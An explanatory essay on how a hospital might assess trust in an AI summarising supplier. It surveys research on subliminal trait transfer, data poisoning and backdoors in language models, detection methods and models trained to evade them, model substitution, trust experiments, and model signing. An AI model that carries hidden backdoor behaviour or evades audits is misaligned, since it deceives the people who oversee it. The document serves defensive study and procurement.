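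Even a tester who suspected such a trait could miss it. Nief and colleagues trained one student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals when the conversation opened with the standing instructions used in training. Without those instructions, it mentioned them in 13%, not much above the original model's 9%. Feng and colleagues found that many students gave their own model's name when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

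Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences in fairly small models, and nobody knows how often a serious defect spreads this way. They still give the hospital a good reason to ask the new firm which base model it used and which models wrote its training data. If those models belong to the same family, the hospital should test specifically for any known faults in that family.

### Poisoned training data

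Builders take much of a base model's training text from public websites, where strangers can add to it. Deliberately placing harmful documents in training data is called data poisoning. Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data. The largest models therefore seemed protected, because even 0.1% of their data is a very large amount of text.

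In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of an attack depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents were meant to make each model write gibberish in one specific circumstance and behave normally otherwise. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their data.

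Souly and colleagues found much the same in later training, where they planted a tendency to comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether the models learned this tendency. The poisoned models also scored about as well on standard capability tests as unpoisoned ones, so a buyer comparing scores would have had no warning.

A buyer therefore can't assume that a few bad documents are harmless because the dataset is huge. Knowing the dataset's name helps only a little, since 250 documents are easy to overlook among many millions. It helps more to know how the builder filtered the data and what training came afterwards. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one planted behaviour, but they didn't test whether such defects survive the full process that turns a base model into an assistant.

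Work from 2026 suggests that many, but not all, planted effects fade when models are trained to follow instructions. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied poisoned data that made models favour one named entity over another. After this training, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

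*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked planted behaviours through three stages of later training. When poison made up 0.01% of the data or less, the behaviour appeared on at most 1.4% of the relevant prompts after the last stage. But in one setting with 0.1% poison, the success rate rose from 0.2% in the base model to 20.0% after the last stage, so testing only the base model would have revealed almost nothing. Each low-rate result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures could easily change.

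The number 250 isn't universal either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed. Souly and colleagues' finding is best read as evidence that, at least up to 13 billion parameters, diluting the poison with more clean data doesn't make a model safe.

### Tests that do find hidden defects

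*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer of a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can plant defects in it that no practical test will detect. Most real defects are probably much easier to find, and some recent methods have done very well at finding those that researchers planted.

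*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that exposed the hidden behaviour in all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers selected these seven from 13 models, using rules fixed in advance. A model qualified if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. The perfect score therefore applies to fairly pronounced behaviours. By the same sampling argument as before, seven successes out of seven are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 65%.

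Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found planted defects without running the model. The method searches a model's weights, which are its stored parameters, for traces of the input that sets off the defect. It correctly identified part of that input in all 14 ordinary cases, across two small models. When Khilar tested it on eight models trained to evade it, the traces were still in the weights, but the method no longer singled them out. Khilar has not fixed this weakness.

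*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, had more mixed results. The researchers built about 800 poisoned models, along with clean ones for comparison. They assumed that an investigator has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Three automated searches never found the input that triggered the defect. Trying some 24,000 candidates did find it wherever the defect worked reliably, but the researchers had included the correct input among them, which a real investigator could not count on. Some poisoned models' safety training was also unusually easy to bypass in general, which could justify a closer look at a model even when nobody can find the exact defect.

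People can succeed at this work too. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective.

The hospital may need the builder's help to use the most promising of these methods. Khilar's method and the investigation that Hughes and colleagues had in mind both require the model's weights, which a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives. The builder therefore decides whether such a test can take place, and its willingness to let an outside expert run one is a trust signal.

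The builder's honesty also affects how well a test works. A dishonest builder can study the published methods and train its model to evade them, as Khilar did. If the hospital suspects the builder of hiding defects, it should raise p, its estimate of the chance of a defect, and lower t, the share of defects it expects the test to catch.

### The model tested and the model served

All of this assumes that the hospital tests the same model it will later use. When it sends notes to a provider's computers and gets summaries back, it can't see which model wrote them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "model substitution" for cases where a provider advertises one model and, deliberately or by mistake, serves another. The replacement might be a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version, a model from a different family, or a version with extra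 training. Smaller and compressed models are usually cheaper to run, so a provider can profit from the switch.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned the problem into a standard statistical one. An auditor collects answers from a trusted copy of the advertised model and from the service, then tests whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source. The researchers tried candidate tests on one million answers from five models.

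*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the equality test to three of the resellers it examined, which sell access to well-known models. At one reseller, answers sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from those of the official models on tests of mathematics and science. The paper cautions that passing the test doesn't prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the answers the auditor sampled.

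A mismatch doesn't prove cheating either. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 78% of cases in which a different base model was answering. It flagged only 8% of cases in which the provider had slightly changed a setting that controls how varied the answers are. But it flagged 61% of cases in which the provider had kept the same model and changed how much it reasoned before answering. A hospital that saw a flag would therefore want to ask about settings before accusing anyone.

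The meaning of a flag also depends on the seller. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 5% chance that a long-established provider has switched models and a 40% chance that an obscure reseller has. Using the 78% and 8% figures, a flag raises those chances to about 34% and 87%, while an audit that finds nothing lowers them to about 1% and 14%. The same flag might justify calling the established provider and immediately ending dealings with the reseller.

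Partial substitution is harder to catch. If a provider sends one request in twenty to a cheaper model, an audit of 80 requests will include only about four answers from that model, which may be too few to change the overall pattern noticeably. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) studies such mixtures using 16 models from ten families, including swaps within a family, and tries to estimate the substitute's share of requests.

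### Changes after the test

An honest provider can also end up serving a system the hospital never tested, just by improving its product. Suppose the new firm updates its system every month and each update has a 1% chance of introducing a hidden defect. After a year without retesting, the chance that at least one update has introduced a defect is about 11%, however good the original test was. If the known developer is more careful, with a 0.1% risk per update, the chance is about 1.2%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how quickly an old test result loses its value. A test that catches 99% of defects had reduced the difference in risk between the two systems to 0.1 percentage points, and within a year it would be back to about 10.

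Retesting after each update helps only to the extent that the test catches new defects. If the hospital used a test that caught 30% of them and kept missing the rest, the new firm's figure would fall only from about 11% to 8%. The hospital would also need to know that an update had happened. It could run a fixed set of notes through the system every week and compare the summaries, using the kind of statistics auditors use to detect substitution. This might reveal an unannounced change, but the hospital would still have to find out whether the change made the system worse.

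A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. In the wolf experiment, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation determined whether the trait was obvious or nearly invisible. An application firm can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon without touching the model, and might not consider this an update. A useful test report therefore lists the instructions and settings as well as the model version, ideally in a signed record that the hospital can check later.

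The hospital could ask the supplier to freeze the whole system so that the test result still applies to what doctors are using, but then the system wouldn't receive repairs.

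## Experiments with people: how the builder's name changes trust

The calculations so far assume that the hospital gives evidence about the builder its proper weight. Real doctors and managers may give it too much or too little, and researchers can measure this by showing people the same AI system under different names. If two groups use the same system and trust it differently, the name has raised or lowered trust, but it can't have made trust in that system more accurate. To test whether information makes trust more accurate, researchers need systems that differ in quality, so that people have good ones to choose and bad ones to avoid. Three of the experiments below keep the system or its answers the same for everyone, but the last one, a laboratory market, does not.

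### One model with two nationalities

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested whether Americans resist arguments from an AI system they believe a Chinese company built. In April 2026, 403 US adults read a short introduction to a new chatbot, described to some as DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and to others as ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. The researchers had invented both brands, and everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

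Participants first said how much they agreed with one of two statements, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. The chatbot then argued against their view for three rounds, and they answered the same question again.

After reading the introduction but before the debate, participants rated the chatbot on two kinds of trust. "Functionality" trust is about ability. "Human-like" trust combines benevolence and integrity, which participants' answers hardly separated. The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations, a small effect. A randomly chosen person who had read about the American chatbot would report more of this trust than one who had read about the Chinese chatbot about 57% of the time. Functionality trust was almost identical in the two groups.

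This is a fairly sensible way to react to a country label. A company's nationality is little evidence of whether its software works, but it might be evidence of whose interests the company serves. However, the experiment can't show whether participants' suspicion was deserved, because they had no other information about either company and the model was the same.

The suspicion made no detectable difference to how far the debate moved participants' views. The difference between the American and Chinese labels was well within what chance would produce. On a scale where 100 means complete agreement with the chatbot's position, participants moved from 25.4 to 35.8 on average, though some of this movement may have had other causes because no comparison group skipped the debate.

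A small study can easily miss a real difference, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit. They set the limit at 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest effect their study was designed to detect, and the data ruled out anything larger (p = 0.037). The result was even clearer for functionality trust (p = 0.003). The test narrowly failed for how objective the chatbot seemed after the debate (p = 0.063). It also failed for attitude change within each topic, since splitting the data by topic halves the number of people.

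Judging from the study's other statistics, the limit of 0.28 amounts to about 5 points on the 100-point scale, and the whole debate moved people by only about 10 points. The survey answers therefore rule out a label that cut persuasion by more than about half, but not one that cut it by a quarter. The researchers also report a Bayes factor of 12 in favour of no difference. This compares no difference with an alternative that allows for much larger effects, so it isn't strong evidence against a small one.

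The transcripts give better evidence. Another model, GPT-5.5, rated the position in each of the participants' 1,209 messages without being told which label the writer had seen. The two groups moved towards the chatbot's position by almost exactly the same amount, and the equivalence test passed even with a limit of 0.20. Participants in both groups conceded more points as the debate went on. Only 10 messages insulted the chatbot or its origin, 4 in the American group and 6 in the Chinese one. But the ratings were only modestly related to the change people reported, so they don't settle the question completely.

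Resistance depended more on the person and the topic than on the label. People who scored high on collective narcissism, an inflated, defensive belief in their own group's greatness, changed their minds less whichever label they saw. People also conceded more slowly on surveillance than on social media, though this difference appeared only in the transcripts, not in the survey answers.

The researchers excluded 40 people who could not recall the chatbot's name or country. The message counts imply that 222 people remained in the Chinese group and 181 in the American one. If the groups started out equal, chance would produce an imbalance this large only about one time in twenty. If people forgot the American label more often, perhaps because it was less striking, the remaining groups may have differed in ways that random assignment was meant to prevent. The exclusions also limit the result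 to people who noticed the label, and many ordinary users might not notice it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that labelling an AI system's origin may, by itself, offer weak protection against foreign influence operations. That is plausible for a polite chatbot in a short conversation about a subject in which neither the United States nor China has an obvious stake. They note that people might react differently to a manipulative chatbot, or to a Chinese one arguing about Taiwan. The study also included only people in the United States and used GPT-4o, an American model whose arguments reflect its origin.

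It can be reasonable to distrust a speaker and still be persuaded. Someone who hears a good argument that social media harms concentration can assess it without knowing who made it. The source matters more when people have to take its word for something. A doctor reading a summary of patient notes has to do this, because the summary contains no argument to assess. The hospital therefore shouldn't assume that its staff would ignore a label as these participants did.

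### Warnings of political bias

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a different kind of message did make a chatbot less persuasive. The 2,144 US participants each held at least one of six economic beliefs that mainstream academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves or that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

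Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read a general notice that AI systems may be biased and aren't a definitive source on contested issues. The third group read that models like ChatGPT learn from a lot of material that leans towards the other party, and might therefore be subtly biased against their side. The fourth group read the same warning and facts about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

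Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 with the warning about training data, and by 0.86 when the warning also mentioned Altman's politics. The warnings reduced persuasion by 23% (95% confidence interval 9–35%) and 28% (16–40%). The stronger warning reduced the share of people who abandoned the belief from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general notice had almost no effect.

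Telling people who led the builder added little to the effect of the claim about the training data. The gap between 23% and 28% is small enough to be chance. The warning about data may already have convinced people that ChatGPT was on the other side, in which case the photograph would only have confirmed what they believed.

These warnings didn't make trust more accurate. The researchers used only true facts about Altman, but they chose different ones for each party. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised their party. ChatGPT can't be biased against both parties on the same question, yet the warnings worked on both, with no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats. People's reactions therefore depended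 on which true facts the researchers had selected.

This is a problem for anyone who tries to judge a builder by facts about its leaders. A large company's record usually contains enough facts to support several different impressions. A competitor or politician can pick the ones that suit them, so checking each fact doesn't help much unless someone also checks how the facts were chosen.

In this experiment, extra distrust also left people with less accurate beliefs, at least by economists' standards, because the chatbot was correcting mistakes. The same distrust would have protected people if the chatbot had been spreading mistakes. A warning that lowers trust in good and bad advice equally would be useful only where bad advice is common or especially harmful.

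Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued more than the control group, and they showed little sign of dismissing what the chatbot said out of hand. The extra arguing mostly seems to have helped them keep the belief they started with, though arguing can be a good way to examine a claim.

The stronger warning also lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and their willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again by 0.20. Some loss of general trust is reasonable, since the warning mentioned "large language models like ChatGPT", but an accusation against one builder can reduce trust in its competitors whether or not they have the same fault.

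### Why the warning did more than the label

The two experiments don't quite show that people ignore where an AI system comes from but care about its politics, partly because of their sizes. The stronger warning changed participants' final answers by about 0.22 standard deviations, which is smaller than the limit of 0.28 that Liu and colleagues used, so their survey answers could not have ruled out an effect as large as the warning's. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a different calculation leads to the same conclusion. A 28% cut in persuasion would have been about 3 points in Liu and colleagues' study, and the equivalence test ruled out only differences of more than about 5. Their transcripts are the main reason to think that the label had less effect than the warning.

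If the warning had a stronger effect than the label, the wording probably explains much of the difference. Participants who read only that ZhengheAI was Chinese had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese company would want to mislead them about social media, and it is hard to see why it would. The warning described a fault, its cause and the subjects it would affect, including the one participants were about to discuss.

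The warning also told people that the chatbot was biased against them. The general notice mentioned bias without specifying against whom, and it had almost no effect. This suggests that people responded less to the possibility of error than to the idea that an opponent was speaking. Liu and colleagues offer the related explanation that Americans may feel more hostility towards the other party than towards a distant country.

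The tone also differed. The introduction to ZhengheAI praised it as state of the art and a showcase for Chinese innovation, which may have offset some suspicion, while the warnings contained no praise for ChatGPT. Many participants also already knew ChatGPT, but none had any experience with ZhengheAI.

Liu and colleagues counted only people who remembered the label. DiGiuseppe and Robison's reported effect covers all participants, of whom between 76% and 80% correctly recalled whether they had read about a bias and which one. Among people who took in the warning, the effect may therefore have been somewhat larger than 28%, which would make the contrast with Liu and colleagues' result slightly greater.

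A direct comparison would need the same people, topics and chatbot, with some participants seeing only a country label and others reading a specific accusation about the same company. Until someone runs that study, the difference in wording is a reasonable but untested explanation. It does suggest that a manager at the hospital who has a particular worry about a supplier should tell doctors what to look for, because the supplier's name alone is unlikely to convey that worry. For example, the manager might worry that the supplier's base model learned mostly from adult records and may handle children's notes badly.

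### Citations, ratings and the company's own explanation

People also judge an AI system by what surrounds its answers. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) gave 4,927 US adults answers to nine search questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. They kept the wording the same for everyone and changed only the presentation. They ran the experiment in spring 2024, when these summaries were still new, so reactions may have changed since.

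One group saw the text laid out as an ordinary search result and read that AI had not produced it. Participants who knew it came from AI trusted it less on average and were less willing to share it with a friend. But the difference in trust is the least secure of the main results, because it was the only one whose statistical significance changed when Li and Aral rechecked their findings with a method that repeatedly reshuffles people between groups.

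Adding links to sources made people trust the AI answers more. Trust rose by about the same amount whether all the links were valid or some were broken, irrelevant or invented. Links raised trust more among readers without a college degree and those who had never worked in technology.

The faulty version of an answer usually had only one bad link among its references, so the contrast was smaller than it may sound. A reader could check a link, find that it worked and reasonably trust the answer more. For two of the nine questions, the researchers changed nothing because Google's own references were already faulty. Links raised trust significantly on only three of the nine topics. Still, on average, links made readers trust the answers more even when some of the support was missing.

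By Spence's condition, links are a poor signal unless someone checks them, because a language model can produce an invented reference as easily as a real one. Readers in this experiment seldom caught the bad links. Readers with more trust in the AI answers clicked on more links but spent less time on each answer, which doesn't suggest careful checking.

The experiment also tested a crude form of reputation. Some participants saw what percentage of users had supposedly found the information helpful. The percentages were random, between 65 and 95 for some answers and between 5 and 35 for others. High percentages led to more trust than low ones, although they were unrelated to the quality of the answers. Reputation can make trust more accurate only if the ratings behind it are informative, and these participants had no way to tell that the ratings were random.

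In a more honest approach, the researchers highlighted statements with valid references in green and those for which they had found conflicting evidence online in orange. This lowered trust in the answer as a whole, even when participants saw both colours. Some of the loss may have been justified, since the orange passages were doubtful. The researchers asked only about the whole answer, so we can't tell whether people kept trusting the green statements and became wary of the orange ones, which would have made their trust more accurate.

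One group also read an account of how the AI search works, which the researchers had adapted from Google's own. According to this account, the system's design significantly reduces false answers, but the system can still misread its sources. Reading it had no effect on trust on average, though people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more afterward. So a company's description of its own product seems to have the most influence on the people who are least able to assess it.

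These reactions give builders an incentive to raise their trust scores by adding links and favourable ratings and leaving doubtful passages unmarked, whatever the quality of their answers. If the hospital is considering summarising software that links each sentence to the original note, it can protect itself fairly easily by having somebody check a few hundred links before it buys. Doctors would then have a reason to place some trust in the links, even if they rarely clicked on them.

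### A market with good and bad systems

In all three experiments, the underlying model or text stayed the same, so any difference in trust between the groups was a reaction to presentation. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which quality varied, so they could see whether information helped people choose well. Their 330 participants made 30 decisions each: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Every correct answer earned 30 coins, which the researchers later converted into a small payment.

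Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%. (One passage in the paper gives 15% as the bad systems' error rate, but the payoffs make sense only if it is their accuracy.) The bad systems were therefore much worse than a coin toss, so choosing one was an unusually damaging mistake. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. The researchers didn't tell participants how many, but participants learned after each decision whether the answer had been correct.

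Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy in an earlier test. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, whose scores didn't carry over to real use because they had learned from poor data. A final group, tested only with nine bad systems, saw both the test scores and the quality of the data. The hospital is closest to the group that saw test scores but not data quality.

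These numbers determine how useful each piece of information is. If there are six bad systems, for example, four good systems and two bad ones have high scores. Somebody choosing among the six high-scoring systems has a two in three chance of getting a good one, and will be right 65% of the time.

| Bad systems out of ten | Right answers when choosing at random | When choosing among high test scores | When data quality is also known |
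|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 90% |

The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time, so using AI made sense for a typical participant whenever only three systems were bad. With six bad systems, it made sense only if the participant had test scores, and with nine, only if they also knew the data quality.

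Test scores helped participants avoid bad systems, cutting the odds of choosing one by about 91% when three were bad, 60% when six were and 55% when nine were. Earnings rose by 36 coins per task of ten decisions with three bad systems and by 24 with six, or roughly one extra correct answer in ten. With nine bad systems, the gain was only 8 coins, which could easily be due to chance. Adding information on data quality in that market raised the gain to 91 coins, about three extra correct answers in ten.

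A test score therefore helped least in the market where most products were bad, while information about data helped a great deal there. This matches the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, in which a weak test did little to raise confidence in a system that already looked doubtful. The measured gain from information about data is an upper limit, because the data-quality label was always correct and only 30 people saw it.

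A regression by Erlei and colleagues suggests that showing test scores made up for about two-thirds of the loss from doubling the number of bad systems. Without scores, participants earned 39 coins less per task with six bad systems than with three. With scores and six bad systems, they earned 14 coins less than people who had no scores and faced only three. Erlei and colleagues say the benefit was large enough to offset the doubling, which slightly overstates this result.

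The scores helped people choose between systems, but didn't help them decide how often to use AI. In the groups that saw names alone or names with test scores, participants handed over about 60% of their decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. A typical participant would have earned the most by always using AI when three systems were bad and never using it when nine were, so reliance fell by only about a quarter as much as it should have.

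Participants overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Their estimates barely improved over 30 decisions, even though they found out at once whether each answer was right. Doctors who discover a missing allergy months later, or never, would have far less feedback to learn from.

After each decision, the researchers replaced the ten systems with a new set, so participants could not find a reliable brand and return to it. People who saw only brand names chose bad systems about as often as they would have by picking at random. The names might have helped more if people could have followed them from one purchase to the next and the quality of each brand had stayed the same.

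Participants with complete information (both test scores and data quality) could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, and they almost always avoided the bad ones. Yet they used AI for only 57.7% of their decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins, or about five correct answers out of 30. The researchers suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. For the hospital, finding a trustworthy supplier may not be enough, because some doctors will probably keep writing their own summaries.

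## Supply-chain records and the attacks they can and cannot stop

The data-quality labels in that market were always true, but the hospital would have to get such information from suppliers, who may leave things out or make mistakes, or even from an impostor posing as a supplier. Governments and software companies have proposed standard records of what an AI system contains, along with digital signatures that reveal whether anyone has altered the records or the system. The records and signatures help a great deal against some attacks but hardly at all against others.

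### The G7 list

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and their suppliers. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidance on an SBOM for AI, *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*. Its 50 elements, grouped in seven clusters, supplement the ordinary SBOM because an AI system also contains ordinary software.

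| Cluster | Main elements |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Who wrote the record, when, with what tool and at what stage of development; the author's signature; which components contain or derive from others |
| System-level properties | The whole system's name, producer, version and components; how data moves between them; what happens to users' data; the intended use |
| Models | Each model's name, version, producer, licence and hash (a kind of fingerprint for a file); its training methods, limitations and lineage |
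| Dataset properties | Each dataset's content, origin, sensitivity and licence; how people collected, cleaned and labelled it |
| Infrastructure | The software needed to run the system; a link to a list of hardware, if there is one |
| Security properties | Protective measures, certifications, the producer's security policy, and where to look up known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | Results of security tests; operating figures such as uptime and the time taken to resolve incidents |

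The announcement by the French agency ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), uses the words "minimum requirements", but the G7 document states that the elements are not mandatory and create no requirements or standards. A supplier can therefore ignore the list unless a contract or another rule requires the same information.

The base model has no element of its own. It belongs under "model description", which also covers the model's capabilities, limitations and software dependencies. A supplier could also name it under "model producer", which can list every company that took part in the training, or in the metadata that records which components derive from others. But a supplier could fill in all 50 elements truthfully without naming the base model. The list also has no element for the system's accuracy at its task, because the performance indicators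 concern security and smooth operation.

### A record for the new firm's system

Suppose the new firm, which has not named its base model, sends the hospital a record for its note-summarising software. The table below uses invented entries and leaves out most of the routine ones.

| Element | The firm's entry | What the hospital should make of it |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM author and signature | The firm; no signature | Easy to fix, so ask for a signed copy |
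| SBOM timestamp | Eleven months ago | Worrying if the firm updates its system every month |
| System data flow | Blank | Very worrying, because patients' notes may be going to another company |
| Model name and producer | The firm's own product and the firm itself | True, but no help in finding the base model |
| Model description (lineage) | Blank | Very worrying, because the firm must know which model it adapted |
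| Model hash value | "Unknown" | Reasonable if another company runs the model and the firm never receives the file |
| Dataset provenance, later training | "Notes from two partner hospitals" | A useful start; ask about permission and whether the notes include children's |
| Dataset provenance, base model | "Unknown" | Common; ask how the firm looked for faults |
| Vulnerability referencing | Blank | Somewhat worrying; ask where the firm would announce a fault |
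| Operational performance | 99.9% uptime | Says nothing about missing allergies |

The firm can truthfully call itself the producer because it did the last round of training. The hospital should still ask which model the firm started from and which companies' computers will receive the notes.

A blank could also mean that the firm doesn't know, won't say or forgot to fill in the form. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes that suppliers record each gap as a "known unknown". Friedman and Leiserson expect many such gaps, because the makers of the largest commercial models often treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. Writing "withheld by the model provider" takes the firm very little effort and lets the hospital take the question to the right company.

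Such a record is most useful when somebody discovers a fault later. If the hospital used 40 AI products and researchers found a hidden defect in a popular base model, staff could search complete records in minutes to see which products used that model. Without the records, staff would have to write to every supplier and wait, while doctors kept using the affected products.

### How signing works

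A record is of little use if somebody can alter it or swap the model it describes. The basic protection is a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (64 characters for SHA-256, a common method). Changing one digit in a model file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The hospital can compare the hash of the file it receives with the hash of the model it tested. But somebody who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash posted beside it too.

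A digital signature deals with this with a pair of keys. The firm keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. An attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for a different file.

AI models usually consist of several files, such as the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, developed OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) so that one signature can cover them all. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, gives more detail on checking it. The procedure is roughly this:

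1. The firm computes a hash for every file in the model.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with its private key and stores the result in a separate signature file, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. The hospital checks that the signer is the firm it expected, and that the signature matches the manifest.
5. It computes the hashes of the files it received and compares them with those in the manifest. If any file differs, the check fails.

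OMS accepts many kinds of keys, including ones that only the owner vouches for. A valid signature made with such a key shows only that the files came from whoever holds it, so the hospital needs another way to identify the holder, such as a key printed in the contract. Anyone who steals a private key can also sign harmful files with it, which is why some signing systems issue certificates that expire soon after use.

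Signing during training and verifying before every use would prevent most of the compromises that Google (2025) identified in the making of a single model. If the firm signs only at publication, the signature can't reveal that an employee altered the model after training but before signing. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. Its paper reports that Nvidia has signed every model in its catalogue since March 2025.

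The same method can protect statements about a model, and a signed statement is called an attestation. CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity (this is the file the firm produced), provenance (the firm made it from these inputs by this process) and other properties, such as a test score. Each claim has a named signer, and buyers decide which signers to believe. In September 2025, the OMS software could sign a model's files but did not yet support signed provenance claims.

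### What a signature leaves open

Suppose the new firm claims it trained its model on adults' and children's notes. If the claim is on an unsigned web page, a reseller or an intruder could have written it. If the firm signs the claim together with the model's hash, the hospital knows that whoever controls the firm's key made this claim about this exact model, but the claim may still be false. The hospital gets independent evidence only if somebody else, such as an auditor, inspects the training data and signs a statement about what it contains. Even then, the hospital should ask what the auditor saw, because an auditor who only read the firm's own description has checked very little.

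Signing is a weak signal by Spence's condition, because it is equally easy for an honest firm and a dishonest one. But it does make a lie easier to trace to the firm that told it. If the hospital later learns that the training data contained no children's notes, it can use the signature to prove to other buyers or a court what the firm claimed.

A firm can also sign something false in good faith. The base model's training data may have contained a few hundred poisoned documents without the firm's knowledge, and its signature on the resulting model would still be valid. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But it also claims in the same paper that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which is hard to believe. If a signed model leaves out drug allergies, the signature helps prove that the firm published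 the faulty model.

Signatures on model files also do little for a hospital that uses a model over the internet, because the hospital receives only the model's summaries, not its files. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif states that no commercial system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data. Sharif proposes a way to do this, but it is one person's proposal, not a standard. Until this kind of signing is available, a provider could sign one model and serve another, and customers would have to rely on the statistical tests for model substitution.

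### Impostors and abandoned names

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. A firm that handles patients' notes might want it. Within weeks, someone using the account name Open-OSS uploaded an imitation to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to The Hacker News (2026), the impostor copied OpenAI's description word for word and added a program that stole information from Windows computers.

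The security company HiddenLayer found the imitation on 7 May, and Hugging Face then took it down. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports over 200,000 downloads in a day, but says the figure was likely artificially inflated. Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026) reports that the imitation topped the site's trending list in under 18 hours. Download counts and trending lists are a crude form of reputation, and here they probably attracted victims.

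Anyone who insisted on a signature from OpenAI would have detected the imitation. Checking only that the files had a valid signature would not have helped, because the impostor could have signed them too. Buyers need to know whose signature to expect and confirm that identity somewhere other than the page they are checking. An SBOM would have been less useful than a signature, because the impostor could have copied one as easily as the description.

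Impostors can also fool a company's own staff. In one demonstration, a researcher registered a Hugging Face account in a company's name. Employees assumed it was official, joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and alter. Signatures would have revealed any alterations to anyone who checked, but would not have kept the models private. The employees needed a reliable list of the company's official accounts to know that this one was fake.

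A model's name can stay the same while its owner changes. On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of an account name and a model name, and many programs fetch models by that address alone. Saraf and Balassiano, security researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) that after an owner deleted an account, anyone could register its name and upload a different model at the old address.

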